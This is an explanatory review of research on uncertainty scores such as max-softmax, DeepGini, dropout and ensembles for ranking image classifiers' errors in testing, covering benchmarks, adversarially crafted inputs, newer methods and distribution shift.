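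Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on ImageNet, including dropout and a five-member ensemble. All were based on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. After choosing the settings for each method, they trained it with five random seeds and reported the mean, minimum and maximum. Most methods had an AUROC for misclassification within 0.014 of the single network's. At the single network's error rate of 21.5%, a difference of 0.014 in AUROC is only about 0.011 in APFD.

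For each method with several outputs, Mucsányi and colleagues considered 14 ways of turning the outputs into a score, including entropy, maximum probability and disagreement, and used the one that performed best. This favoured those methods, but dropout and ensembles still did little better than a single network. Because each method could use a different score, the main comparison does not show whether averaged confidence or disagreement ranks errors better.

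Two evidential networks, which learn to output a distribution over possible softmax outputs in a single pass, did much better than the other methods on AUROC. But they were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods. The researchers also measured each system's accuracy as it declined to classify more and more of its most uncertain inputs. This measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking. The evidential networks no longer did best on it, and only a few methods beat the single network. So, as the ten-input example also suggests, a high AUROC alone does not show that a method is better overall.

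The ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to other tasks, and results from Mucsányi and colleagues may explain why. They repeated their ImageNet experiments on CIFAR-10, and for nine of 13 tasks the rank correlation between the order of methods on the two datasets was 0.5 or less. They advise testing methods at the scale at which they will be used.

Like the supervisor study, these ImageNet tests evaluate each method on its own predictions, not on how well it finds the errors of a separate, fixed network.

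### Does disagreement add information?

The supervisor study gives little support to the idea that ensembles are valuable because their members disagree on difficult inputs. If that were the reason, mutual information, which measures that disagreement, should predict errors better than the max-softmax of the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's mutual information caught 59% of errors and its max-softmax caught 64%. With dropout, the figures were about 43% and 49%. On traffic signs, the two ensemble scores had the same results.

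One reason may be that members disagree mostly where each of them is already unsure. Mucsányi and colleagues split predictive entropy into average member entropy and mutual information for 12 methods on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Scores that rank inputs so similarly can't contribute much separate information. Some of the correlation comes from the data, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training set. But the correlation was at most 0.45 when they used a related way of splitting the uncertainty and replaced average member entropy, the usual estimate of ambiguity, with disagreement among human labellers.

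In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement among members gives ensembles something a single network cannot offer. They trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five random seeds for each. They measured disagreement as mutual information and as the variance of the members' softmax values, summed over the classes.

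The variance has a simple relation to DeepGini:

DeepGini of the mean output = average DeepGini of the members + variance

For example, suppose one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.5, 0.5). Their DeepGini scores are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The mean output is (0.7, 0.3), which has a DeepGini score of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the sum of the variances of the two classes, which are 0.04 each.

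Abe and colleagues compared the variance among ensemble members' predictions on ordinary test images with that on images from other sources, on which the networks made more mistakes. Members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as supporters of ensembles had predicted, but they were also individually less certain about those images. Among inputs with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on both kinds of image, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. In contrast, an exact Bayesian model of a small artificial problem still had more variance on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from the posterior.

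This does not quite show that disagreement is useless for ranking errors, because the comparison is between averages over many inputs. Among inputs with equal average uncertainty, those on which members disagree most could still be wrong more often. Abe and colleagues did not report AUROC for errors in their main results.

### Could one larger network replace an ensemble?

The same variance also measures how much averaging improves the predictions. The Brier score is the squared distance between a softmax output and the correct answer, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. For every input,

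Brier score of the mean output = average Brier score of the members − variance

In the two-member example, if the first class is correct, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The mean output scores 0.18, an improvement of 0.08. If the second class is correct, the members score 1.62 and 0.50, which average 1.06, and the mean output scores 0.98, again an improvement of 0.08. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves the Brier score on an input, whether or not the averaged answer is right.

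Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves on the same inputs as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084. For each image, they calculated how much each improved on one ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81, and 0.76 on a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The correlation was about as high as they would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of similar quality. Comparing an ensemble of VGG-11 networks with the wider network gave a similar result.

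They also found that ensembles did about as well on unfamiliar images as single networks with the same performance on ordinary images. Dropout and ensembles of different network designs gave no extra robustness either.

This is good evidence that a larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy and the general quality of its probabilities. It is only indirect evidence about error ranking, because the Brier score combines ranking with calibration and accuracy. A developer choosing a system to deploy could try either a larger network or an ensemble, although Abe and colleagues note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. A tester assessing an existing network cannot replace it with a larger one, and only needs to know whether extra networks find more of its errors.

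### How many members or passes are enough?

The Brier score formula also gives a rough idea of how gains grow with ensemble size. If the members come from independent runs of the same training procedure, the expected variance among M of them is σ²(1 − 1/M), where σ² is the variance among an unlimited number. This equals the expected improvement from averaging, so an ensemble of M members is expected to achieve a fraction 1 − 1/M of the largest possible gain.

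| Members or passes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest gain in Brier score | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The same formula applies to independent dropout passes, but σ² is then the variance between passes through one network, which may be much smaller than the variance between separately trained networks.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* tested ensembles of five to 15 members. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), those tests showed that five members improved considerably on a single network and that going beyond ten added little.

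Weiss and Tonella tested every ensemble size from 2 to 50 and every number of dropout passes from 2 to 100. With about 20 of either, accuracy on the accepted inputs was close to what it was with many more. The variation ratio needs more votes than that, so a tester with five ensemble members would do better to use the max-softmax of the mean.

Raising the dropout rate does not replace running more passes. Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on three tasks and used average precision, which is similar to the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how well the scores detected errors. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. Raising the rate further made little difference at first but eventually harmed error detection, and on CIFAR-10 the decline began at about 0.4.

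### Do the comparisons repeat training often enough?

Because training is partly random, a small difference between two methods may reverse if researchers retrain them. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters by comparing six methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, on five regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number. For each method and each of five training set sizes, from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 training sets and trained from scratch on each.

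They measured performance by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution with the true value and is lower for better predictions. They then used a Bayesian model to estimate the probability that dropout was better than an ensemble on average. A probability near 1 favours dropout, one near 0 favours the ensemble, and one near 0.5 means the data do not clearly favour either.

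| Task | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 30 | 0.014 |
| Artificial data | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 200 | 0.019 |
| Strength of concrete | 200 | 0.450 |

Which method did better depended on the size of the training set, and the pattern differed between tasks. On the concrete data, the probability stayed below 0.95 even with 500 examples.

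A single run could also mislead where the average result is clear. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout scored 0.192 on average and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 between runs. If a researcher trained each method once, on separately drawn data, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.023, larger than the 0.014 gap between the averages. Assuming normally distributed results, about one such comparison in four would rank the methods in the wrong order. With five runs of each method, about one in twelve would.

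The classification studies vary in strength. Weiss and Tonella report no repeated training for their main supervisor comparison, so the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing one ensemble with one single network. Galil and colleagues tested each pretrained network once, but dropout with entropy did worse than the single-network baseline on all 11, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The 11 results are not fully independent, though, because eight of the networks belong to the VGG family. Mucsányi and colleagues and Abe and colleagues used five seeds.

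Five seeds may be enough on ImageNet, where the networks train on more than a million images and results should vary less between runs than with 50 examples. The regression experiments also used small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and did not test whether dropout or an ensemble ranks misclassified inputs better. They still give good reason to distrust small differences from a single training run, especially when labelled training data are scarce.

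## What happened when Hu and colleagues tried to mislead the scores?

Most of the test sets described so far contained natural inputs, random corruptions or adversarial images from standard attacks. Hu and colleagues instead created inputs designed to make uncertainty scores fail. Adding these to ordinary test sets cut the average test relative coverage of the max-softmax score from 0.70 to 0.09, which is worse than random selection. The weaknesses are real, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers built the inputs and counted the errors.

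The study first appeared as a preprint in July 2023. The journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), reports the same maximum fall in coverage, 86.85%. The preprint lists results for each network, so readers can check its averages.

The study uses two kinds of input. Uncertain correct inputs (Type1 in the paper) are those the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. They use up labels without revealing errors. Confident errors (Type2) are inputs the network misclassifies with high confidence, so a tester who starts with the most uncertain inputs reaches them last. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* warned about confident errors in 2019. Its example was an altered image that people see as an ostrich but a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence.

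### Building the inputs

The study covers five image datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs. It uses two networks for each dataset, with accuracies from 72% to 99%. Each test set contains 10,000 images, except the traffic sign set, which contains 12,630.

Hu and colleagues compared random selection with eight methods for finding errors. Four are familiar: max-softmax, DeepGini, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) and Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the variation ratio. The others are:

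- MCP, which groups inputs by their two most likely classes and takes the closest calls from each group in equal numbers
- ATS, which uses the three largest softmax values to choose a varied set of inputs
- PRIMA, which makes many small changes to the input and the network, then trains a model to rank inputs by how the predictions change
- TestRank, which trains a model on each input's logits and on the labels of similar inputs.

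The study did not include softmax entropy, the margin score or deep ensembles.

A genetic algorithm produced the misleading inputs by repeatedly altering an image and keeping the most promising versions:

1. Start from an image with a known label and create a population of 200 versions.
2. Stop if any version meets the conditions in the table below.
3. Otherwise, keep the version with the highest fitness, and mix the pixels of other high-scoring versions to make new ones.
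4. Change the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of the new versions, within a limit on how far any pixel can move.
5. Repeat for up to 200 rounds.

For an uncertain correct input, fitness rises as the largest softmax value falls and as the gap between the top two values shrinks. For a confident error, fitness is the probability of the second most likely class until the network gets the image wrong, and then its confidence in the wrong answer.

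| Dataset | Uncertain correct: largest softmax value | Uncertain correct: gap between top two | Confident error: largest softmax value | Pixel change limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | at most 0.5 | at most 0.01 | above 0.95 | 0.5 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.01 | above 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Traffic signs | at most 0.3 | at most 0.05 | above 0.95 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.05 | above 0.5 | 0.05 |

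The pixel limit is meant to keep each image recognisable, so that its original label still applies. The MNIST limit is too loose to guarantee this, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. The four image transformations would rarely go that far, but some altered digits may no longer have a clear correct label.

Hu and colleagues varied the labelling budget from 1% to 10% of the test set. At each budget, they added as many misleading inputs as the tester could label, so at 10% they added 1,000 to most test sets.

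### Coverage before and after

The table gives averages over the ten networks at a budget of 10%.

| Method | Coverage, original data | Coverage, uncertain correct inputs added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
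| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| MCP | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| TestRank | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

On the original data, max-softmax and DeepGini were among the best three methods on all ten networks. MCP did well with ten classes but poorly on traffic signs and CIFAR-100. It groups inputs by ordered pairs of classes and takes inputs evenly from each group. With 100 classes there are 9,900 such pairs, far more than the budget, so its selection becomes close to random.

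Uncertain inputs that the network classified correctly hurt the two softmax scores most. ATS and PRIMA kept more of their coverage. The researchers suggest that ATS did so because it looks for variety as well as uncertainty, and PRIMA because it checks whether small changes alter the prediction. Such changes may not alter it for some of the new inputs, even though the network is nearly undecided.

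Abbasishahkoo and colleagues later left PRIMA and ATS out of their comparison, partly because Hu and colleagues had found them slower and less effective than simple scores. On CIFAR-100, PRIMA took about 50 times as long as DSA, and ATS about 80 times. But they were less effective only on the original data, where DeepGini beat each of them on nine of the ten networks. With uncertain correct inputs added, PRIMA and ATS had the highest coverage of all the methods.

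No method reliably found confident errors. Random selection found 9% of them because the tester labelled about 9% of the enlarged test set. Only TestRank did better, averaging 14%, because it found 87% on one SVHN network. It averaged about 6% on the other nine networks.

### The fall with uncertain correct inputs is largely built in

The algorithm searches for inputs whose largest softmax value is low and close to the second largest. Max-softmax and margin scores use these properties to identify likely errors. The algorithm also uses the true label to reject any input that the network misclassifies. A tester who ranks inputs by confidence, lowest first, will therefore put many of these correctly classified inputs near the top.

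This would happen even to a perfectly calibrated network. Suppose such a network gives its top class a probability of 0.5 on each of 2,000 altered images. It gets about 1,000 of them right. If the algorithm keeps only those, all the remaining images are classified correctly but have softmax scores that indicate high uncertainty, although the network's probabilities were accurate before the selection.

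The number of added inputs matters as much as their design. If 1,000 added inputs all rank above every original input, they use up a budget of 1,000 and coverage falls to zero. Adding 100 would do much less harm. On CIFAR-10, DeepGini's top 1,000 inputs for the VGG-16 network included about 465 of its 861 errors. If 100 uncertain but correctly classified inputs ranked above these, the tester would still label the top 900 original inputs. The 100 skipped inputs should contain errors at no more than the average rate for the top 1,000, so the tester would miss at most about 47 more errors, and coverage would fall from 0.54 to about 0.49 at worst. The study did not vary the number of added inputs separately from the budget.

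The test shows that low confidence doesn't prove an error, and that someone who controls the inputs can make a tester waste labels. It doesn't show how often this happens when nobody manipulates the inputs.

Dropout kept a coverage of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for max-softmax. This suggests that the dropout passes provide some information that a single softmax output does not. But the algorithm optimised the inputs against the ordinary softmax output, so the comparison favours dropout. An algorithm that also optimised the inputs to make the dropout passes disagree might reduce dropout's coverage further.

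The results do not show how well a deep ensemble would do. Several separately trained networks might agree confidently on an image about which one network is highly uncertain. The ensemble would then rank the image as likely to be classified correctly. This depends on how often inputs that mislead one network also mislead others trained on the same data.

### Why confident errors lower coverage even when nothing else changes

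If a score depends only on the input and the trained network, adding confident errors to a test set can't reduce the number of errors a tester finds in the top 1,000. Every added input is an error, so when one replaces another input in the top 1,000, the number of errors there stays the same or rises.

Test relative coverage can still fall, because it divides the errors found by the smaller of the budget and the total number of errors. The LeNet-1 network for MNIST makes 193 errors, and DeepGini's top 1,000 inputs contain 92% of them, or about 178. Adding 1,000 confident errors brings the total to 1,193, so the denominator rises from 193 to the budget of 1,000. DeepGini ranks none of the new errors in its top 1,000, so the tester labels the same images and finds the same 178 errors, but coverage falls from 0.92 to 0.18.

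The same calculation reproduces DeepGini's reported coverage on nine of the ten networks, apart from rounding.

| Network | Errors in original test set | Original coverage | Errors found | Errors found ÷ 1,000 | Reported coverage with confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 193 | 0.92 | 178 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 113 | 0.95 | 107 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 1,245 | 0.57 | 570 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
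| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 415 | 0.73 | 303 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,256 | 0.54 | 540 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 861 | 0.54 | 465 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Traffic signs, LeNet-5 | 2,100 | 0.63 | 796 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 874 | 0.64 | 559 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 2,311 | 0.79 | 790 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 2,828 | 0.63 | 630 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

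Coverage falls most on the most accurate networks because they started with the fewest errors. On CIFAR-100 the errors already exceeded the budget, so the denominator stays at 1,000 and coverage does not change.

The traffic sign figures seem to contain a mistake. Ten percent of 12,630 images is 1,263, but the reported values are consistent with dividing by 1,000. This makes DeepGini's coverage on the LeNet-5 network appear to rise from 0.63 to 0.79 after the researchers added errors it could not find. Dividing by 1,263 instead gives 0.63 for LeNet-5 and 0.44 for VGG-16.

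DeepGini's main weakness here is that it misses all the added errors. This also follows from how the researchers built those errors, since an input with a softmax value above 0.95 always gets a low DeepGini score. The drop in coverage adds little to this finding and can wrongly suggest that the tester found fewer errors than before.

DSA's results are harder to explain. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, its coverage fell from 0.74 to 0.34, but by the argument above it should not have fallen. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added inputs changed the distances between the test and training data. But DSA measures each test input separately against the training data, so adding one input cannot change another's score. Until someone explains the discrepancy, for example by finding an error in the code, DSA's fall to the level of random selection is weak evidence against DSA.

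The preprint's reported average drop of 39.80% with confident errors is also unreliable. The calculation uses original-data coverages of 0.93 for MCP and 0.76 for TestRank, but another table gives 0.47 and 0.25, which match the averages of the individual networks' results. The 39.80% figure also includes random selection, whose coverage rose because there were more errors to find by chance. With the lower coverages, the average drop is about 26%, or about 32% without random selection. The preprint's average drop of 52.49% with uncertain correct inputs also includes random selection, and is 58% without it.

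### Retraining on the selected inputs

Developers often retrain a network on the errors that testers find, so Hu and colleagues tested how the misleading inputs affect retraining. They split each test set in half, selected inputs from one half, retrained the network on those inputs and the training data, and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

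| Selection method | Original data | Uncertain correct inputs added | Confident errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | +4.04 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +3.94 | +0.60 | +2.25 |
| Max-softmax | +3.91 | +0.40 | +2.28 |
| ATS | +2.74 | +0.90 | +2.12 |
| MCP | +2.58 | +0.90 | +2.06 |
| DSA | +2.32 | −1.30 | +0.32 |
| PRIMA | +1.72 | −1.91 | +0.85 |
| Random selection | +1.62 | −0.97 | +0.54 |
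| TestRank | +1.35 | −1.86 | +0.73 |

According to the preprint, 55 of 80 retrained networks became less accurate when the data included uncertain correct inputs. Its detailed table shows 55 of 90, because it includes ten networks retrained on randomly selected inputs. Without those ten, 48 of 80 became less accurate, which is still more than half.

Random selection also made the network worse on average, so uncertainty scores cannot be the only cause. One likely reason is that the half the researchers used to measure accuracy also contained uncertain correct inputs. The original network classified all of these correctly, often by a margin of less than 0.01, so retraining could turn some of them into errors but could not raise accuracy on them.

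By a rough calculation, this effect alone could reduce a gain of 4.04 points to 0.29, DeepGini's average. With a test set of 10,000 images and 1,000 added inputs, each half holds about 5,000 ordinary images and 500 uncertain images that the network classifies correctly. A gain of 4.04 points on the ordinary images means about 202 more correct answers. If retraining also turned 186 of the 500 uncertain images into errors, the net gain would be 16 images out of 5,500, or 0.29 points. Part of the reduction may have another cause, since retraining on inputs that the network already classifies correctly probably improves it less.

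DeepGini still did better than random selection in all three settings, but the misleading inputs reduced its advantage. The advantage was 2.4 points on the original data, 1.3 points with uncertain correct inputs and 1.8 points with confident errors.

### How common are these inputs in natural data?

Both kinds of input occur naturally, but not in the proportions the study used. The CIFAR-10 VGG-16 network had classified about 535 of DeepGini's top 1,000 inputs correctly and the other 465 or so incorrectly, whereas the uncertain inputs that the researchers added were all ones it had classified correctly. If a tester collected 1,000 natural near ties, many of them would be errors.

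Some natural errors also rank low in uncertainty. On the five networks with fewer errors than the budget, the original coverage equals the share of all errors that fall in the most uncertain tenth of the test set. The other nine tenths contain 5% and 8% of errors on the two MNIST networks, 27% on SVHN with ResNet-20, 36% on traffic signs with VGG-16 and 46% on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. Not all of these errors have confidence above 0.95, so the percentages are only upper limits on the share of errors that are both above 0.95 and outside the top tenth.

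On MNIST with LeNet-1, the 1,000 added confident errors make up at least 84% of all errors, while at most 8% of the natural errors ranked outside the top tenth. The gap is smaller for CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where the added errors make up at least 54% and at most 46% of the natural errors ranked outside the top tenth. The scenario is therefore much less realistic for the most accurate networks, although a shift in the data can also make confident errors more common.

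Standard adversarial attacks can cause similar failures, even though they don't target the scores. Li and colleagues built test sets that were half natural images and half adversarial images from five attack algorithms. DeepGini's APFD was 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on SVHN, about the same as a random order. The other three softmax scores were also close to chance. But DeepGini reached 84.3% on ImageNet-100, and 75.8% and 82.7% on two text datasets, for which the researchers used different attacks.

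### FAST, RTS and other replies

Hu and colleagues conclude that a method should not rely only on the output probabilities, and suggest combining them with features of the input. Their results give this advice limited support, because DSA and TestRank both use more than the softmax output and neither resisted the misleading inputs well. Later methods nevertheless use the same idea.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, address confident errors. They start from an observation about the network's internal features, which are the outputs of its neurons or, in convolutional layers, of its filters. Features that contribute little to confident correct predictions can contribute a lot to confident errors. Removing them should lower the confidence of errors more than that of correct answers. The method has four steps:

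1. For each class, collect training examples that the network classifies correctly with a confidence of at least about 0.9.
2. Switch off the features of one late layer, one at a time, and measure how much the average confidence for that class falls.
3. Mark the features with the smallest effect, for example the lowest 5%, as noise for that class.
4. For each test input, switch off the features marked for the class the network predicted, run the remaining layers again, and compute DeepGini or another score from the new softmax output.

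This resembles dropout, but FAST chooses which units to remove and needs only one extra partial pass through the network. Across eight networks on four image sets, its average APFD was 85.4% on clean data, against 83.0% for DeepGini and 82.3% for Monte Carlo dropout. On corrupted data the figures were 73.6%, 71.2% and 71.2%. At small budgets, FAST's test relative coverage was 10% to 18% higher than that of the softmax scores, depending on the image set. Ranking 10,000 inputs took about two minutes, most of which went to measuring the features, a step a tester has to do only once.

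Step 4 has the same problem as using an ensemble's confidence to find a fixed network's errors. If removing the noisy features makes the network confident in a different class, the new DeepGini score is low even though the original answer now looks doubtful. One minus the new probability of the original class would be a better score.

Chen and colleagues tested FAST on natural and corrupted inputs. They did not test it on the confident errors from the robustness study, and they did not target uncertain correct inputs. If an input has nearly equal probabilities for two classes, those probabilities may stay nearly equal after FAST removes a few features, so the input would stay near the top of the list.

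RTS (robust test selection), published in 2023, more directly addresses the problem of wasting labels on inputs the model classifies correctly. It divides the unlabelled inputs into noise, probably correct inputs and suspicious inputs, and gives each group a different priority. Within each group, it ranks the inputs using their softmax values. It is slow because it forms the groups by comparing each test input with the training set.

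In 2026, Li and colleagues retested both methods alongside their own, DuFP. The table gives APFD in percent on three image sets. In the last three columns, half of the images are adversarial.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST, half adversarial | CIFAR-10, half adversarial | SVHN, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 83.7 | 77.2 | 88.7 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
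| FAST | 82.0 | 76.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| RTS | 77.6 | 70.7 | 79.9 | 61.1 | 50.3 | 45.9 |
| PRIMA | 85.4 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| DuFP | 87.5 | 78.8 | 90.9 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 65.8 |

FAST did not repeat its earlier success in the retest. It scored below DeepGini on all six clean datasets, by from 0.3 points on the two text sets to 6.3 points on ImageNet-100. One of FAST's developers co-authored the retest, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. The settings may be part of the reason, since Chen and colleagues had found that removing too many features lowers APFD sharply and that applying FAST in an early layer can do harm. The ImageNet-100 network is also a vision transformer, which the original experiments did not include.

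RTS was six to nine points below DeepGini on the clean image sets. It had the best result on corrupted Fashion-MNIST images, at 58.9% against DeepGini's 54.8%, but was behind on corrupted CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It took between ten and 37 minutes per dataset, and its published code did not work with the transformer networks. These results do not support using RTS in place of a softmax score on ordinary data.

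DuFP computes two scores from the network's next-to-last layer. The ambiguity score reflects whether the training examples near the input support the predicted class or its strongest rival. The atypicality score is high when the input lies far from the predicted class's training examples, even if no other class is a plausible rival. It can therefore catch confident errors that a softmax score misses. The final score weights the two scores 0.8 and 0.2 on most datasets.

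DuFP is close to DSA, but it estimates density from many neighbours and adds the atypicality term. It had the best APFD in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and condition. On clean data, its lead over DeepGini ranged from half a point on ImageNet-100 to five points on one of the text sets. On the three half-adversarial image sets in the table, the lead was 6 to 16 points. DuFP ranked each of these three sets in 11 to 35 seconds, but it needs the labelled training data.

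DuFP's developers ran this comparison themselves, so another team should repeat it. The retest of FAST shows how much a method's lead can change when other researchers choose the networks. The DuFP comparison also left out the uncertain but correctly classified inputs from the robustness study. Those inputs might fool DuFP's ambiguity score too, if the altered images lie between two classes in the network's internal representation.

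## When does distribution shift break the ranking?

Distribution shift breaks the ranking when it changes the network's chance of error on some inputs without a matching change in their scores. The images in the robustness study had this property by design, but it also arises by accident, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or a wildlife camera photographs a species missing from the training data. Lower accuracy alone does not break the ranking. If the network makes more mistakes but they still get the highest scores, the tester finds more errors.

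### Detecting errors and detecting shift

Many studies of shift measure whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which is a different task from separating wrong answers from right ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of an ape from a breed missing from the training data is a shifted input, so a shift detector should flag it. If the network still recognises the animal as an ape, an error detector should not flag the photograph.

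Detecting shifted images and detecting errors can require very different rankings. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ordinary images, of which the network misclassifies 50, and 1,000 shifted images, of which it misclassifies 300. A perfect shift detector scores every shifted image above every ordinary one. If its order within each group is random, its AUROC for errors is only 0.72, and a tester who labels the 300 highest-scoring images finds about 90 errors. With a perfect error detector, the tester would find 300. That detector's AUROC for shift would be about 0.63 if it ordered the correctly classified images at random.

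Detecting shifted inputs and predicting misclassification are nearly the same task when the network gets every shifted input wrong and almost every ordinary input right. Otherwise, a method's performance on one is weak evidence of its performance on the other.

### Corrupted inputs

Noise, blur and similar damage remove some of the evidence that a network relies on. Its softmax outputs usually become flatter, even on images that it still classifies correctly. Many errors already had uncertain outputs, so their uncertainty scores can rise less, and the scores of errors and correct inputs overlap more. For example, if both sets of scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and the averages are 2 for errors and 0 for correct inputs, the AUROC is 0.92. If corruption raises the average for correct inputs to 1 and leaves the average for errors at 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

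Part of this loss is unavoidable. On an image too noisy for anyone to recognise, the network can only guess, and no score can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Another part comes from the network itself. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, point to feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same internal representation as a familiar one. The softmax output is then also similar, so the uncertainty score can be low even when the answer is wrong.

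The drop in AUROC under distribution shift varies between studies. In the 2022 replication, adding corrupted images lowered the AUROC of the max-softmax score on Fashion-MNIST from 0.90 to 0.81. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the AUROC for predicting a vision transformer's errors on ImageNet fell less, from 0.878 on the ordinary validation images to an average of 0.854 over 77 shifted test sets, 75 of which contained corrupted images.

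The best-known early study of corruption, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), mostly measured calibration. It applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes and an ensemble of ten networks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table shows this error for the median corrupted test set and for the 75th percentile, which represents a more severe shift.

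| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles kept their calibration best as the corruption grew more severe. Temperature scaling helped less at high severity because developers choose the temperature using ordinary validation data, so it corrects only the model's overconfidence on that data.

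Calibration results don't show which method ranks errors best. For example, temperature scaling more than halved the median calibration error on CIFAR-10, even though mild temperatures barely change how the inputs are ranked.

The ImageNet results for dropout show that good calibration does not guarantee good predictions overall. Dropout's median calibration error was less than half that of the single network, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The Brier score also reflects accuracy and ranking, so dropout was probably worse on at least one of them.

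Ovadia and colleagues came closer to measuring error detection when they computed accuracy on predictions above a confidence threshold. For blurred images, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the single network on high-confidence predictions. But a better calibrated network also puts fewer wrong answers above a fixed threshold, so this result does not separate ranking from calibration.

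They also doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network to test whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Widening the network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and severe corruption. Abe and colleagues later found that single networks could match ensembles on unfamiliar images when both performed equally well on ordinary images. Both findings can hold if doubling the width was not enough to match the ensemble's performance on ordinary images.

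### Inputs far from the training data

Most image classifiers have used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out this property formally.

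Take an input x and move away from the origin along the ray αx, with α growing. The number of regions is finite and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region never returns to it. Beyond some distance, the ray therefore stays in a single region, where the logit of class i is

z_i = α s_i + a_i

for some constants s_i and a_i. The gap between the top class k and another class j is

g_j = α(s_k − s_j) + (a_k − a_j)

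If the logit of class k has the steepest slope in α, its lead over every other logit grows without limit as α increases, so the largest softmax value tends to 1. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5α, the largest softmax value is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 4 and 0.993 at α = 10.

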